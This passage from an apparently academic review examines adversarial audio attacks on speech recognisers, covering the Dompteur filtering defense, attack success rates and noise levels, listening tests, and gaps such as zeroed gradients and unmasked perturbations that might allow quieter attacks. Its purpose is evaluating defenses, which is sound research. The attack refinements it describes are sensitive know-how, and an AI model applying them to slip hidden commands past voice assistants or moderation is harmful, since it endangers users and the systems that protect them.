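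Of these attacks, the room-robust ones come closest to an adaptive attack on a defense, but they were designed to survive room acoustics, not codecs. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) has the best listening test of an attack computed against a deliberate defense. Its defense removes the parts of the spectrum below the masking threshold plus a margin Φ, along with everything outside 200 to 7,000 Hz. Unlike the defenses described so far, it also retrains the recogniser, Kaldi, on the filtered speech. The researchers then attacked it with full knowledge of the filters, trying to make Kaldi transcribe 50 recordings as "send secret financial report". For each recording, they tried four learning rates and kept the successful attack with the least noise.

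| Recogniser | Successful attacks | Mean segmental signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, ordinary attack | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, masked attack | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

The segmental ratio averages the decibel values of 16-millisecond segments, so noise in the pauses counts heavily. A negative value means the perturbation is stronger than the speech.

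Eisenhofer and colleagues' main result is that the defense forced the attacker to add 24.33 dB more noise. That is the difference between 8.7 and −15.6 dB, and the second number is an average over two recordings. At a margin of 6 dB, where nearly all the attacks still worked, the difference is 13.4 dB. The stronger settings modestly reduce accuracy for ordinary users, raising the WER from 5.9% on unmodified Kaldi to 7.8% at a margin of 14 dB.

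In a listening test, 355 people on Mechanical Turk rated recordings from 0 to 100. Each of six sets, made from speech, music and birdsong, contained the original, a deliberately degraded version, a masked attack on plain Kaldi, and attacks on the defense at margins of 0, 6 and 12 dB. The researchers chose their cleanest examples for the 12 dB setting, which favours the attacker. Which version people heard explained 82% of the variation in ratings for speech, 76% for music and 69% for birdsong. These percentages overstate the effect of the attacks alone, because they include the original and the degraded version, which were bound to get very different ratings. Still, people are unlikely to have missed a perturbation stronger than the speech.

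### Does forcing an attack into the open count as stopping it?

No usable defense can stop an attacker from submitting a plain recording of the command, so Eisenhofer and colleagues think defenders can aim for the more modest goal of making attacks audible to people. They write that an audible attack "significantly loses its malicious impact in practice".

This assumes that someone is listening. Many recognisers process voicemail, meeting archives or uploaded videos that nobody plays back, and a voice assistant can pick up a command in an empty room. But an attacker with no audience doesn't need adversarial audio and can simply play the command aloud. Audibility therefore matters only where there are listeners, because it gives them a chance to react.

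That reply is good for spoken commands but weaker for other attacks. Someone trying to get a video past automatic moderation needs the audience to hear the real words and the recogniser to miss them, and the audience may put up with some hiss. The callers in Mathov and colleagues' wiretapping scenario would also be willing listeners. Even with spoken commands, an assistant may have carried out the command before a listener objects.

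There is little sign that listeners who notice the noise recognise it as an attack. Yakura and Sakuma recount a test of *CommanderSong*'s altered songs in which about 65% of participants noticed abnormal noise but only 2.2% realised that the lyrics had changed. When Yakura and Sakuma gave their own listeners a list of possible phrases, at most 8% picked the right one for any clip, and 64% to 76% were unsure. In Ettenhofer and colleagues' study, one of the 25 participants made out a single word of a target phrase, "please". People also report noise in nearly a fifth of untouched recordings, so anyone who treated all noise as an attack would raise many false alarms.

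Eisenhofer and colleagues concede much of this. They say an attacker should ideally have to change the audio so much that a person would hear the target phrase, and they leave that to future work.

Asking people to write down what they hear may miss some of what they perceive, which would favour the defense. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, studied synthetic commands that recognisers accept and that people reportedly hear as meaningless noise. Their participants couldn't transcribe these commands, but they could tell them from closely matched sounds that weren't speech, finish common phrases that began in them, and solve simple arithmetic problems posed in them. However, these participants were paying attention to the strange sound, with no other speech on top of it, so they were much better placed to notice something than someone half-listening to a slightly hissy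 recording. If a perturbation is stronger than the speech, the listener doesn't need to understand it to distrust the recording.

The argument also assumes that the measured loudness is close to the lowest that would work, and this seems to be its weakest point. Carlini and Wagner made their undefended attack 7 dB quieter just by changing the loss function, although the result was reliable only with greedy decoding. The two measured increases in loudness for attacks that defeat rounding differ by far more than 7 dB.

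Eisenhofer and colleagues' attack has a similar weakness. Wherever their filter removed part of the spectrum, they also set the gradient to zero. As with rounding, the gradient therefore gave no indication that raising a removed component above the threshold would let it through. At a margin of 6 dB, the attack succeeded on 10 of 50 recordings with the smallest learning rate and on 43 with the largest. They attribute this to small steps getting stuck in local optima, but it would also happen if the optimiser could cross the threshold only by accident. They show that the attack had converged, but an attack with a poor gradient can converge on a poor solution, and a straight-through gradient might find quieter perturbations.

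Another gap in the evidence is that none of the adaptive attacks in the first table tried to hide the perturbation under the speech; they limited its peak or energy instead. In Ettenhofer and colleagues' quality ranking, where 1 is best, the robust attack, which is designed to work when played in a room, averaged 3.68 without masking and 2.56 with it. The ordinary attack, which doesn't work at all when played in a room, averaged 2.58. With masking, then, listeners ranked the robust attack about as well as the ordinary one, at a signal-to-noise ratio 19 dB lower. Masking did less to conceal the attack, since people called only 6% of the masked robust recordings clean.

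A defender can reply that some transformations leave no room for a masked perturbation. Eisenhofer and colleagues' filter deletes exactly the region where one would hide, and the original masked attack never succeeded against it. The case is less clear for mel inversion and LPC. Masking allows noise up to about 6 dB below noisy speech, which typically raises the level in a band by only 1 dB, and it allows far less under a pure tone. Small changes spread over many bands were evidently enough to fool Lingvo, which also works from the energies in a bank of frequency bands and measured the changes directly. Qin and colleagues' masked perturbations fooled it on all 1,000 recordings they tried. Hussain and colleagues' attack had no masking term, so it doesn't show whether such changes would also be enough after mel inversion.
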